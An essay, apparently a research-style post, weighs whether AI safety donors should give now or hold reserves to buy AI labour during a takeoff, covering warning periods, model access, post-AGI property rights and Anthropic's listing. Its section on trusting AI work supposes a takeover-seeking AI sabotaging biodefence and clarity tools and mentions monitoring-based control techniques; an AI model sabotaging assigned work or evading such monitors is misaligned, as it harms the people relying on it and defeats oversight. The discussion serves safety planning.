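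A fixed date is also a problem because the takeoff may come before it. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports two AI researchers' estimates of the chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo puts it at over 50 per cent and Ege Erdil at around 20 per cent. If this happened in 2028, a donor that had given only 5 per cent by the end of 2029 would have held back the other 95 per cent during the period it was saving for. The 5 per cent makes more sense as the amount to give if no takeoff has started.

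On that reading, the two sides may be closer than they look. Suppose a donor plans to give 5 per cent by the end of 2029 if there is no takeoff, and 65 per cent if there is one. With a 50 per cent chance of a takeoff, it would give 35 per cent on average, which is within Manifund's range. With a 20 per cent chance, it would give 17 per cent. The two sides still disagree about how much to give before any warning, and the answer depends on whether AI labour will be as useful, and as easy to buy, as the plan requires.

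### How long the warning period might last

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that her plan needs a period in which AI systems can transform safety research but are not yet beyond control. That period has to last at least six months to a year even if no one slows AI progress. If AI went from useful to vastly superhuman in days or weeks, people probably wouldn't notice until it was too late. She guesses that, by default, it would take about 12 months to get from the automation of AI research to vastly superhuman AI, which leaves little room for error.

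There is no good way to check that guess yet. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published by the AI policy research institute GovAI in autumn 2026, estimates that years of AI progress could shrink to "months or less". Only part of that range is long enough for Cotra's plan. Davidson and his colleague James Tillman discussed what might slow the process in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). Some of the most important advances in AI show their benefits only at large scale, so automated researchers that can run only small experiments might miss them, which would give a donor more time. But Davidson doubts that a shortage of data would stop an intelligence explosion, and AI companies hold most of the information that could settle the question.

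A company might try to lengthen the period by pausing. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that Anthropic in effect plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, then use its lead over competitors for safety research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. At the rate in the example above, one extra month would let the donor place another $120 million, but placing the whole $500 million reserve would take more than four months.

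An agreement among several companies or governments could add far more time. Cotra would like the one-year transition to take at least ten years. A donor with a large reserve therefore has a strong reason to pay now for policy work that might make such an agreement possible. People also disagree about when the transition starts. In *Import AI 477*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) wrote in October that the world was evidently in the early stages of the singularity, another name for runaway AI progress. If he is right, some of the months in Cotra's one-year transition may already have passed.

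### Whether AI will be good at safety work

A takeoff needs AI systems that are very good at AI research, but they might be good at little else. Cotra gave 80,000 Hours the example of systems that excel only at helping future models learn from less data. Everyone might know for six months that a takeoff was under way and still have no AI that could help with biodefence or policy. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that such a narrow system wouldn't be very dangerous in itself. Cotra replied that it might suddenly find a design for a general system, and by then the useful months would be over.

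She thinks technical safety research is fairly well protected against this, because much of it looks like ordinary machine-learning research. In 2025, AI was already greatly speeding up the work of her friends who do that kind of research, but it helped her much less in deciding on grants. She expects the gap to persist because developers can train a model most easily on tasks where success is quick to recognise, such as writing code, which they can run to see whether it works. They can also reward a model for writing a persuasive plan, but training one to lead thousands of people through a year of carrying out the plan is much harder.

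The technical side is moving fast. GovAI reports that by August 2026, AI systems were completing 26 per cent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. By September, OpenAI's systems were routinely completing research tasks that would take its staff days. When Cotra gave her interview, the best trial she could cite had found that AI tools slowed software developers down, though she didn't expect that to last.

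These figures come from work on making AI more capable. Much of the same skill should carry over to safety experiments, which also involve writing code, training models and analysing results. The figures are weaker evidence about whether AI can choose the right experiment, and almost no evidence about whether it can persuade a legislator. One commenter on Chen's *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) said that AI systems were now superhuman at forecasting, which is a hopeful sign for their abilities outside engineering. But forecasting, like engineering, has the quick feedback that makes a skill easy to train, because events soon show whether a forecast was right.

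Funders may be able to fill some of the gaps during the takeoff. Cotra suggests using AI systems that are good at AI research to build others that are good at biodefence or moral philosophy. This would take up some of the months available, and a developer would have to be willing to put research effort into products with few paying customers. A donor who wants such systems could start paying for the training data and tests now.

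### Whether companies will sell their best models

A reserve meant for buying AI labour is worthless if nobody will sell that labour. In *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of a takeoff, the leading company keeps its best systems for itself and releases products only slightly better than its competitors'. Cotra takes this possibility seriously, but she told 80,000 Hours that she expects the early part of a takeoff to be fairly open, with the leading companies within about a month of one another. A company that refuses to sell loses customers to its rivals, and its investors will want the revenue.

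CA23's estimate of Anthropic's lead is consistent with this. A close race therefore helps the donor buy good models but leaves no company with much time to pause for safety. The donor can't count on both open model sales and a long warning period unless governments or the companies agree to slow down together.

Access to the best models may also get worse just as it becomes most valuable. If AI research runs at twelve times its old speed, a one-month lead is equivalent to a year's lead at the old pace. A company that far ahead could keep its best model private and still sell the best product on the market. Cotra was very unsure how things would develop after the opening phase. This is a reason to spend a good part of the reserve early in the warning period, even if the models on sale a few months later would be better.

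The other danger is price, because a company could use the same chips to train its next model and may charge far more for them than a charity can pay. To protect against this, Cotra suggests owning assets that rise in value along with the price of computing. A funder could buy GPUs, rent them out to businesses in ordinary times, and take them back when the takeoff begins, though it would still need an agreement with a developer to run the latest models on them. Buying shares in Nvidia, the chip designer, is simpler. Suppose the price of computing rises eightfold while ordinary shares double. A reserve held in ordinary shares would then buy only a quarter as much computing as before. If half of it had been in chip companies whose shares also rose eightfold, it would buy five-eighths as much.

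In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan models how a company divides its computing power during a takeoff among capability research, safety research and customers. Gan asks where a regulator should find extra computing power for safety. Taking it from customers reduces the services they receive but does not change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research delays the end of the takeoff, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better AI. Which source does less harm depends on how much customers would gain once the takeoff is complete.

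In the model's baseline case, moving computing power from customers to safety early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial danger is smaller. Slowing capability research as well lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point under the best such rule Gan tested. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how well safety research works, but they are encouraging for a donor, who could have much the same effect as Gan's regulator by outbidding commercial customers for computing power and using it for safety research, provided the research is as good as what the company would have done.

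But the donor is also a customer, so a regulator who followed this advice might take away the computing power the donor had planned to buy. Gan discusses a proposal that would help, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, for companies to set aside minimum shares of their computing power for customers and for transparent safety research. Without such a rule, a donor would do well to negotiate access before the takeoff, while it is still an ordinary customer.

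### Trusting and checking the work

AI labour is useful only if the systems are trying to do what the funder paid for. Wiblin suggested this was mainly a problem for alignment research, where the AI would in effect be examining itself. Cotra disagreed, arguing that an AI that wanted to take over would also have a reason to do biodefence badly, because it might want to keep the option of threatening people with a biological weapon. It would also have a reason to sabotage any tool that helped people think more clearly, because they might then realise they couldn't trust the AI.

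Funders can check everything the AI systems produce, but this slows the work down. If they check too little, they may give untrustworthy systems the chance to do serious damage. Control techniques are ways of getting useful work out of a model that may be hostile, such as having other systems monitor it. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she was fairly optimistic about these techniques for early systems that are not yet far beyond human ability. The techniques therefore matter most in the same months when the reserve would be most useful.

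Hiring can still limit what a donor gets from AI labour if experts have to check the results. Suppose a donor pays for 1,000 research results a month and has 20 expert reviewers, who can each check ten a month. Only 200 results can be checked and safely used, and doubling the budget for AI labour wouldn't raise that number. Another 20 reviewers would double it, but they take years to train. If the donor hasn't paid for their training before the takeoff, a larger reserve won't help much.

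Some work is much easier to check than to do. Engineers can test whether a software repair stops an attack, and a second team can rerun an experiment. Arguments about population ethics can't be tested in this way, and a persuasive but mistaken one could mislead people for a long time. This counts against one of MacAskill's proposed uses for the money, because donors would find it hardest to know what they had bought in the fields where AI labour would be most novel.

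Carol N objects more broadly that waiting for better AI and then handing it hundreds of billions of dollars sounds like letting AI take over. MacAskill has spoken of leaving "some aligned AI" to run a foundation, and her objection is strong there because nobody would be left to notice if the AI's aims differed from the donor's. It is weaker against buying a large number of software repairs that people can test. She would rather expand the use of AI for good causes now, while people still have some control over it, which fits well with what Cotra recommends.

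### Work that more thinking cannot hurry

Even excellent and trustworthy AI would not remove every delay. Cotra's examples include manufacturing protective equipment, developing medical treatments, and getting American and Chinese officials to meet and agree on a text. She also sees a limit on how fast purely theoretical work can go. If a solution needs four insights that build on one another, a hundred AI systems can all search for the first, but none can start on the second until one of them finds the first.

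A simple formula shows how much this matters. Say a project has *S* months of steps that nobody can speed up and *P* months of work that AI can share out. If AI makes the shared work *k* times faster, the project takes

*T* = *S* + *P*/*k*

months. Take a project that lasts two years today, with *S* = 6 and *P* = 18. If AI labour makes the shared work ten times faster, the project takes 7.8 months. If it makes it a hundred times faster, the project takes 6.2 months. The second improvement may cost ten times as much, and it saves about seven weeks. With *S* = 12, the project would miss a nine-month warning period however much the donor spent.

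MacAskill worries that giving well may itself be a project of this kind. The staff of a programme that teaches lawmakers to use AI advisers, for example, might run a four-month pilot, fix what went wrong and try again. Three rounds would take a year. AI could redesign the course overnight, but the lawmakers would still need time to attend it and use what they learned.

The worry seems most serious for policy and for new kinds of institution, and least serious for research that happens entirely on computers. It is also partly about when to learn, since a donor can run the first two rounds of the lawmakers' programme before the takeoff and leave only the third for the warning period. Cotra gives similar advice about a treaty between the United States and China. She thinks people need years to become familiar enough with such an idea to consider it, so somebody has to start spreading it long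 before AI systems can draft the details.

### Whether the switch should begin now

Cotra expects many hard tasks to become easy to automate at once during a takeoff, but she said funders shouldn't wait until then to use AI labour. She told 80,000 Hours that her foundation already paid for model subscriptions and API credits for a great many grantees. She wanted it to track this spending separately, keep testing which parts of its grantees' work AI could do, and move money towards those parts. For example, if AI turned out to be especially good at mathematics, the foundation could fund more mathematical kinds of safety research.

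The share of the budget spent on AI labour would then have to rise steeply. If it is 5 per cent today and the funder wants it to reach 60 per cent by the time a takeoff begins in three years, it has to more than double every year. A funder whose share is still 5 per cent after two years probably isn't learning fast enough to spend billions well in the third.

For now, AI labour mostly makes people more productive. Even at Anthropic in August 2026, AI systems either did not do about three-quarters of the research and development or did it under closer supervision than the rest, judging by the figures in GovAI's analysis. Most nonprofits have weaker tools and fewer engineers. While people still have to direct the work, a funder gets more from each trained researcher as AI improves, which strengthens the case for training more. Once AI can replace researchers completely, training another adds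 much less. MacAskill and Davidson's argument applies to that later stage, and a donor who acts on it too soon will have plenty of computing time but too few people who know how to use it.

A funder can test how far the switch from hiring to model access has gone by comparing small grants. Say a safety researcher costs $250,000 a year, and $50,000 of model access makes that researcher 30 per cent more productive. The access then adds as much research as $75,000 spent on salaries, so the funder should buy it. If a second $50,000 of access adds only 10 per cent, it is worth $25,000 in salaries, and the funder would do better to put the money towards another researcher. The point at which hiring becomes the better choice will move as the models improve, and a funder can track it by repeating the comparison every few months.

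Next year's models will do more for the same money, which is a good reason not to buy years of research in advance. Trials, however, are cheap. A donor with $1 billion could spend $20 million a year on AI labour for three years and use only 6 per cent of its capital. It would learn which tasks the models do well and how many of their results hold up when checked, and it would become an established customer of the companies whose models it will need.

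## Whether money still matters after a takeoff

A donor who keeps a reserve for the warning period may not be able to spend it all in time. In the first section's example, the donor still had $440 million of its $500 million when the warning period ended, and the calculation treated that money as worthless. That may be too pessimistic, because if people come through the takeoff safely, the donor may own part of a much richer economy and be able to use superhuman AI to pursue its aims.

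Donors can reach very different plans depending on whether they assume money will still matter after a takeoff. Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, assumes that his money will stop mattering after the singularity, so he aims to give the same amount each year until then. An older model, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, instead maximizes the welfare from the capital left after AGI. The donor in that model funds safety research because extinction would make the savings worthless, but spends only about 3 per cent of the capital a year even when AGI is probably no more than a few decades away.

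### What a saved dollar is worth in each outcome

If AI systems kill everyone or take control, savings are worth nothing. A donor still has reason to consider this outcome when deciding whether to save, because spending the money now could make it less likely. Some people argue that savers can ignore it because no plan would leave them better off, which is reasonable for someone choosing between a pension and a bigger house.

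Savings would also be worth little if people kept control and became so rich that every good cause could find a funder. In *Open Thread 415*, Scott Alexander calculates that after hundredfold growth, $25,000 now in the stock market would become $2.5 million. He adds that people with no savings could live as well as they do today if governments and charities redistributed 1 per cent of all wealth, or 0.0001 per cent after growth on the scale of the solar system. In the United States, charity already redistributes about 2 per cent of income and government about 25 per cent. Almost nobody would then need the money a donor had saved to relieve poverty.

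A saved dollar might do much more if property rights survived and wealth stayed concentrated. Alexander, in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism*, thinks there might be less redistribution after AGI than now. Countries have had to share their wealth partly because they needed skilled workers, and cheap AI labour would remove that pressure. He thinks even the poor might live very well. But a few owners would control the rest of the wealth, and a donor among them could fund things the others didn't care about.

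The last possibility is that a government, or whoever controls the leading AI, seizes the donor's money or replaces the economic system. The donor might then lose everything, or find that the new rulers share its aims and don't need its help. Nobody can estimate the odds of this well, so a donor has to guess and check whether the guess changes the choice between spending now and holding reserves.

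The probabilities and values below are invented. A value of 1 means a dollar does as much good as a dollar granted to AI safety today, and the values account for investment growth.

| Outcome | Probability | Value of a saved dollar | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe or AI takeover | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Abundance, with funding for almost everything | 40% | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Property rights survive amid great inequality | 15% | 2 | 0.30 |
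| Expropriation or a new political order | 20% | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Expected value | | | 0.38 |

On these figures, a dollar kept until after the takeoff does 38 per cent as much good as a dollar granted now. About four-fifths of that value comes from an outcome with a 15 per cent chance. Saving would beat giving only if a dollar in that outcome did more than six times as much good as a dollar granted now. The guess about expropriation matters much less, since doubling it would add only 4 percentage points to the 38 per cent.

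The $440 million left over in the first section's example would then be worth about $167 million of today's grants. Holding back the full $500 million would do as much good as giving $767 million now, compared with $600 million if the leftover money were worth nothing. That is still well short of the $1,040 million from giving away $440 million now and keeping $60 million.

### The case that capital will matter more than ever

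People who expect capital to become more powerful after AGI note that talent is hard to buy today. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000, when he founded the rocket company Blue Origin. SpaceX started two years later with much less money and has achieved far more. Talented people are rare, and a funder without expertise can't easily identify them. Many of them also care too much about their own projects to work on someone else's. AI labour would remove most of these obstacles.

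Meanwhile, people without capital would lose most of their influence. A government has to listen to striking workers if the economy depends on them, but it could ignore them if AI systems did their jobs. Large falls in inequality have come from wars, revolutions, collapsing states and plagues, and almost never from deliberate policy. If that pattern continued, whoever was rich when AGI arrived might stay rich indefinitely. The argument is mainly a warning that states will have less reason to look after their citizens. A donor who accepts it could decide to save, but could equally well decide to act while ordinary people still have some power.

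Economists approach the question by asking what would stay scarce. Land, energy and raw materials would, and so would anything people wanted specifically from another human being, though some parents might come to prefer a robot nanny that never got tired. Most income would go to the owners of the scarce things and of the machines. Philip Trammell, the economist who made the case for patient philanthropy, wrote an essay with Dwarkesh Patel about capital in such a world. They discussed charitable trusts as a potentially growing source of capital, which is encouraging for a donor with a reserve, but they also called for aggressive taxes on wealth.

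In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz found it funny that Trammell and Patel had considered trusts as owners of capital but not the AIs themselves. He also pointed out that a heavy wealth tax is a mild form of not respecting private property. A donor that expects governments to follow Trammell and Patel's advice and tax wealth heavily should therefore expect to lose part of its savings, unless the law exempts charities.

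Investors earn returns today because nobody can produce much without their factories and data centres. If a small machine could turn rock and sunlight into new factories, its owner would have little need to buy or rent the old ones. An investor whose shares had grown a hundredfold by the middle of the takeoff might then lose most of their bargaining power by the end.

### Whether property rights would survive

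Simon Lermen argued in *On Owning Galaxies*, a post from January 2026, that people who expect to trade OpenAI shares for galaxies lack imagination about the future. Their shares could become worthless in several ways even if humanity survives. The United States and China might fight over AGI. A single AI system might plan the whole economy without prices. Or wealth might depend on how the leaders of the winning AI project regarded each person, regardless of what that person had owned before.

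A comment on Lermen's post describes a more orderly path. In this scenario, companies train their AI to behave like a good remote worker, and the government gains a say in the AI's instructions once it sees the national security stakes. Policymakers then ask the AI how to get through the next decades safely. Today's institutions develop into new ones without a clean break, and money keeps its value partly because company owners and policymakers are rich themselves.

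Human survival may also depend on property rights. Humans who can't compete with AI systems would still start out owning nearly everything. If that ownership were not respected, it is hard to see what would keep them safe. So a donor who expects humanity to survive has some reason to expect property rights to survive too, though society could protect everyone's basic entitlements and still cancel the largest fortunes.

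Large fortunes would face opposition even if things went well. *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a future in which pre-AGI wealth becomes permanent ownership of resources in space, and some people buy other people's galaxies. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality*, a July 2026 reply, ranks that future between the 95th and 99th percentile of how well things might go. It calls the future one to be grateful for, but rejects its property rights as a default. Those rights might not last if people who like almost everything else about the scenario oppose them.

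A donor could try to trade away some of this uncertainty before the takeoff. In the table, a dollar is worth 20 times as much under inequality as under abundance, so the donor would gain from a contract that paid it under inequality and took money from it under abundance. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a future with many such deals, in which risk-tolerant people insure others' wealth and some people concentrate their influence where they think the moral stakes are highest. But enforcement in that future relies partly on AI systems that can commit people to their promises. A contract signed in 2026 couldn't be enforced if the courts it relied on no longer existed.

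### Mowshowitz's objection

Mowshowitz's objection to MacAskill goes further than doubts about property. He argues that later money will arrive only after the outcome has been decided. In *AI #181*, he concludes that anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend their philanthropic money as quickly as possible, before the best opportunities to use it have passed. He accepts that donors can hedge across different futures, and he does not object to people saving for their own use.

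He also objects that investing in AI companies may speed up the danger. Stein-Perlman thinks that bets on big AI companies have a negligible effect on the pace of progress. If so, the objection is only a minor reason against holding a reserve, and the main question is still what the money could change later.

A donor would face less competition for influence now than after a takeoff, which supports Mowshowitz's view. A donor who wants future AI systems to respect certain rights can lobby AI companies now to include those rights in the documents that guide how their models behave. Other spending to shape AGI probably amounts to billions of dollars. After a takeoff, the donor would compete with everyone else who had kept their savings, which are worth hundreds of trillions.

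But most of that wealth wouldn't be spent on the same things. Less than 3 per cent of income today goes to broadly altruistic purposes, and only a tiny part of that is for the distant future. If people's priorities stayed similar, a donor with unusual aims might face little competition. People who cared mainly about their own surroundings might also sell claims on remote resources cheaply.

The weakest point in Mowshowitz's argument is that he treats all the good outcomes alike. Humanity could survive and end war, disease and poverty while relying on AI systems that can suffer, without anyone having asked whether they do. An otherwise similar future in which people investigated this early and built systems that don't suffer could be vastly better, but abundant funding wouldn't produce it unless somebody thought the question was worth paying for.

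### Steering among futures in which humanity survives

MacAskill's framework in Forethought's *Better Futures* separates two ways to improve the future. *Surviving* (*S*) is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. *Flourishing* (*F*) is the expected value of the future if that loss doesn't happen, here measured as a fraction of the best future people could feasibly reach. The expected value of the future is *V* = *S* × *F*, so small improvements add roughly

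Δ*V* = *F* × Δ*S* + *S* × Δ*F*

MacAskill's own view is close to one in which *F* is below 0.1. Suppose *S* is 0.8 and *F* is 0.1. Raising *S*, the chance of survival, by one percentage point then adds 0.001 to *V*, while raising *F* by one percentage point adds 0.008. A dollar spent on improving the future would therefore add more to *V* than a dollar spent on preventing catastrophe if it raised *F* by more than an eighth as much as the other dollar raised *S*. If surviving futures were mostly good and *F* was 0.8, it would have to raise *F* by more than the other dollar raised *S*.

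So money that arrives after the danger has passed could still do more good than money spent on preventing it. This conclusion depends on the moral premise that a comfortable future can fall far short of the best one. Someone will put *F* close to 1 in most surviving futures if they think ten billion happy people would be almost as good as anything could be, or if they expect any surviving society to discover and adopt the best way to live. The conclusion also requires the donor to count people in the distant future roughly as much as people alive now.

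*Beyond Existential Risk* examines the opposing view that likely futures are either extremely good or comparatively worthless, which would mean that only preventing existential catastrophes matters. It rejects three possible reasons to believe this: that surviving societies will almost certainly converge on a near-best form, that moral value has an upper limit, and that the best uses of resources are orders of magnitude better than most others, so that missing them would be close to a total loss. The first reason is partly empirical. AI might make convergence more likely by improving moral reasoning, or less likely by letting the first people in power fix their values permanently.

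A donor's steering also has to have lasting effects. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that events other than catastrophes can have effects on astronomical timescales, for instance through values and institutions that people might lock in during this century. If every generation revised the last one's decisions, a donor's influence would fade like that of a medieval endowment. Even if the effects lasted, the donor would need to know which direction was better and provide the money while people were still deciding.

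That last condition is a serious problem for using the argument to justify saving, because steering can begin now. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves recommend starting early on institutions for the rights of digital beings and on the law of property in space. If governments settle those rules in the first year of a takeoff, a donor who waits until the second will be too late to influence them. Waiting is better only if the important choices stay open for longer, or if the donor would push in the wrong direction without the better AI advice available later.

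Money saved until after a takeoff might help people fund goals they share. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues that trade could lead people after AGI to fund such goals together. Suppose 1,000 owners each value a dollar spent on the welfare of digital minds as much as a cent spent on themselves. None of them would pay alone, but if all agreed to give a dollar, each would get the equivalent of $10 in return. With only 50 owners, each would get the equivalent of 50 cents and refuse. A donor could use its savings to organise an agreement among many owners, but it could also help now by supporting policies that spread power more widely, since the agreement needs enough people to join.

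### Buying distant galaxies

The most ambitious use for money after a takeoff would be to buy control of resources in space. One rough estimate assumes about 20 billion reachable galaxies and $500 trillion in world assets. If the galaxies together were worth as much as those assets, each would cost the equivalent of $25,000 invested now. If they sold for less than a hundredth of that, later rulers would probably declare the sales unfair and cancel them, so the lowest realistic price is about $250.

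A billion dollars is two millionths of the world's assets. Suppose the donor's investments increase its share of world wealth a hundredfold before superintelligence arrives, and that the donor can then buy 0.02 per cent of all reachable resources. With *F* at 0.1, using those resources in the best way would add 0.00018 to the value of the future. The table gives a 15 per cent chance that property rights survive amid inequality, which reduces the expected gain to 0.000027.

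For comparison, suppose another $10 billion for AI safety would reduce the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. A grant of $1 billion now would reduce it by 0.1 percentage points and add 0.0001, nearly four times as much. If the donor's investments only kept pace with everyone else's, the grant would add about 370 times as much.

Stein-Perlman reached the same ranking, judging that saving to buy distant galaxies is worse than making more AI safety grants now, even for a donor who expects its share of world wealth to grow a hundredfold. He and a collaborator hoped to publish their analysis in May 2026, but it does not seem to have appeared, so others can't check which assumptions the ranking depends on.

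The purchase might also be illegal. *How to Make the Future Better* discusses restrictions that include bans on owning certain kinds or quantities of space resources, and agreements that would take effect once an intelligence explosion began. Even a legal owner would need someone to protect the claim. There might be nobody in space to enforce contracts and property rights, and Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes surveillance by superintelligent AI in place of a state.

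Stein-Perlman thinks buying galaxies could become competitive if AI safety spending grows enough to use up the better grants. In the example, this would happen if the next billion dollars of grants reduced the chance of catastrophe by only about a quarter as much. He has also estimated that a year's work by all AI safety nonprofits is worth about 50 billion times as much as one more dollar. Since they spend somewhat more than $1 billion a year, the average dollar would be tens of times as valuable as the next one, a much steeper drop than the "several times" in his other estimate. If the steeper figure is right, galaxies could become worth buying at a lower level of spending than it seems. A donor wouldn't need a separate fund to buy them, because it could use whatever remained of its reserve after the warning period.

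## Investment returns and money arriving from other donors

A donor whose $500 million reserve grows tenfold to $5 billion may be no better off. If renting a chip also costs ten times as much by then, the reserve will buy the same amount of AI labour as before. If other funders have already funded the best projects, the donor will be choosing among weaker ones.

A simple formula includes both effects:

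gain from waiting = *G* × *v*(later) / *v*(now)

Here *G* is the factor by which the investment grows, and *v* is the marginal value of a dollar at each date. If *G* is 10, waiting does more good only if a later dollar does more than a tenth as much good as a dollar given now. This is the same comparison the first section made with yearly rates, but it doesn't assume steady growth, because AI share prices and the cost of doing good could both change several-fold within months. MacAskill's case for waiting relies on a large *G*, and his critics mostly argue that *v*(later) will be too low to justify waiting.

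### Whether AI shares can still grow tenfold

Forethought says a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously should expect returns of 10 to 100 times, because the market doesn't seem to be pricing it in. A share price reflects what investors as a whole expect a company to earn. If most of them give little weight to an intelligence explosion, they will sell shares in the companies that would profit from one for far less than a believer thinks they are worth.

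Recent history supports MacAskill's view. Anthropic was valued at $380 billion in February 2026, according to the financial news site Caproasia, and at $965 billion by May, according to Anthropic (2026). The November listing valued it at $1.5 trillion. The company's value grew almost fourfold in nine months, though each share gained less because Anthropic issued new ones.

A donor who buys Anthropic shares now would make ten times its money only if the company reached $15 trillion. A hundredfold gain would require $150 trillion, or 30 per cent of the previous section's $500 trillion figure for all the world's assets. Gains that large would have to come from companies that are still small, from options or borrowed money, or from a takeoff that made the whole economy much bigger. In that last case other people would be richer too, so the donor's influence would grow by less than its wealth.

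The economists Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and J. Zachary Mazlish looked for signs of a coming takeoff in interest rates in their 2023 essay *AGI and the EMH*. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save today, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either belief should push up real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. In a standard model,

*r* = *ρ* + *x* + *θg*

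where *ρ* is people's impatience, *x* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the growth of consumption, and *θ* measures how quickly extra money loses its appeal as people get richer. Take *ρ* as 1 per cent and *θ* as 1. Ordinary growth of 2 per cent then gives a real rate of 3 per cent, while growth of 30 per cent gives 31 per cent. Ordinary growth with a 10 per cent yearly chance of extinction gives 13 per cent. When the three economists wrote, long-term real rates were below 2 per cent, so they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI, safe or unsafe, for decades.

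MacAskill could accept all of this, since it is what he means by underpricing. But rates would also be low if investors were right that no takeoff was near. One reader of Carol N's reply objected that if outsize returns were so easy to get, everyone in a position to follow MacAskill's advice should start a competitor to the trading firm Jane Street. AI shares have risen a lot since 2023, which suggests that the optimists were right about AI profits, but also means that less of the underpricing is left for a new buyer.

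The donor also has to be able to sell in time. An investor who correctly expects a takeoff in 2028 profits too late if share prices don't rise until 2029. Higher interest rates could even push share prices down as the takeoff approaches, because they reduce what investors will pay for profits that are many years away.

An ordinary crash is another risk. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed the next day at $88.30. That was a 21 per cent fall, though the price was still above the $83 at which the company had sold them. US share indexes were at seven-month lows at the time, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). Shares in the chipmaker Cerebras had fallen sharply in the six months after its listing, which The Information's *Cerebras' Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic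 Employees* calls bad news for staff who kept theirs.

Anthropic has also committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That is about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion a quarter. The company had $131 billion in hand before the listing. Both these commitments and a plan to fund a reserve from the company's shares make sense only if revenue keeps growing very fast.

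### If other donors' money grows too

Carol N replies to MacAskill that if AI shares grow tenfold, other donors will gain just as much, because the people who expect a takeoff and plan to give have mostly invested in AI already. In her simple model, a donor's impact is proportional to their share of all philanthropic funding. A donor who gives $1 billion this year might supply half of the total. If the donor waits for the $1 billion to become $10 billion, the $100 billion a year that other donors are waiting to give will have grown to $1 trillion a year, and the donor's $10 billion will be 1 per cent of that.

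The donor's share of giving falls from 50 per cent to 1 per cent because the other donors, who give $1 billion a year now, will be able to give a hundred times as much once they can sell their AI shares. Growth in the value of those shares doesn't change the donor's proportion, since it multiplies everyone's money by ten. A crash wouldn't change it either, since every donor would lose the same proportion. The example therefore depends much more on the $100 billion a year than on the tenfold return.

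The answer also depends on how much good the whole field does as its budget grows. Taken literally, a model based on shares of funding implies the field achieves the same amount whether it spends $2 billion or $1 trillion. The table applies other assumptions to the same example, with other donors giving $1 billion now and $990 billion later. The amounts of good are in arbitrary units and are comparable only within a row.

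| How the field's good rises with spending | Good from $1 billion now | Good from $10 billion later | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to spending | 1 | 10 | Later, by 10 times |
| With the square root of spending | 0.41 | 0.16 | Now, by 2.6 times |
| With the logarithm of spending | 0.69 | 0.01 | Now, by 69 times |

Waiting breaks even if each doubling of the field's spending lowers the value of the next dollar by about a fifth. Stein-Perlman informally estimates that it falls by about half, as it would if total value grew with the logarithm of spending. If he is right, Carol N's conclusion still holds, and her simple model slightly understates it.

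But $100 billion a year is too much for AI safety alone. Informal estimates of all the capital that could go to the field run from $40 billion to $100 billion, so donors giving at that rate would use it up in a year or less. Suppose instead that they gave $10 billion a year, a tenth of the high estimate, and that this grew tenfold along with their shares. The donor's $10 billion would then join $100 billion from others. With logarithmic returns, giving $1 billion now would do about seven times as much good as waiting. Waiting would still be better if a dollar during the takeoff did ten times as much good as a dollar today for reasons unconnected with funding, such as access to AI labour, but not if it did only five times as much.

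Donors also fund different things. A billion dollars for malaria nets doesn't make a donation to research on whether AI systems can suffer any less useful, and the new donors may neglect that research altogether. For someone who funds it, the relevant total is what others will spend on it, and waiting may reduce the impact of their money only slightly. Forethought itself lists the possibility that new money will crowd out existing donors among the considerations against its case, so the two sides differ mainly over how much money will come and what it will fund.

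### How much is coming, and when

The listing gave donors very little money. Anthropic (2026) announced that existing holders were selling only 23.6 million shares, worth about $2 billion, of the 980 million on offer. The company sold the rest and had raised roughly $92 billion before fees after the underwriters bought their extra allotment. But the listing also gave donors a public market where they will be able to sell their shares.

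Much of what they own is under a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set time after a listing. Directors, officers and current and former staff, apart from the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, worth about $26 billion at the offering price. Between 15 December and 2 February, four more releases allow various holders to sell about 1.3 billion shares. Another 1.7 billion follow shortly after Anthropic reports its annual results, and more after each later set of results. MarketWatch took these dates from the prospectus.

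Many of those shares belong to people and companies with no charitable plans. But if staff gave 5 per cent of that first $26 billion to AI safety, their donations would roughly match what the field's nonprofits spend in a year. A donor waiting for the new money to arrive may therefore see some of it within months.

The largest promises differ in how firm they are and in what they are for.

| Source | Rough size | How firm | When it can pay out | Use for AI safety |
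|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic has contributed the shares | When its board decides | None announced |
| Anthropic's seven founders | $112 billion | A promise they could break | Much of it perhaps from November 2027 | The founders decide |
| Anthropic staff and matching gifts | $70 billion | Partly given, partly pledged | Mostly from spring 2027 | Each donor decides |
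| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | A public commitment | No end date in the 2025 announcement | Part of it, under "AI resilience" |

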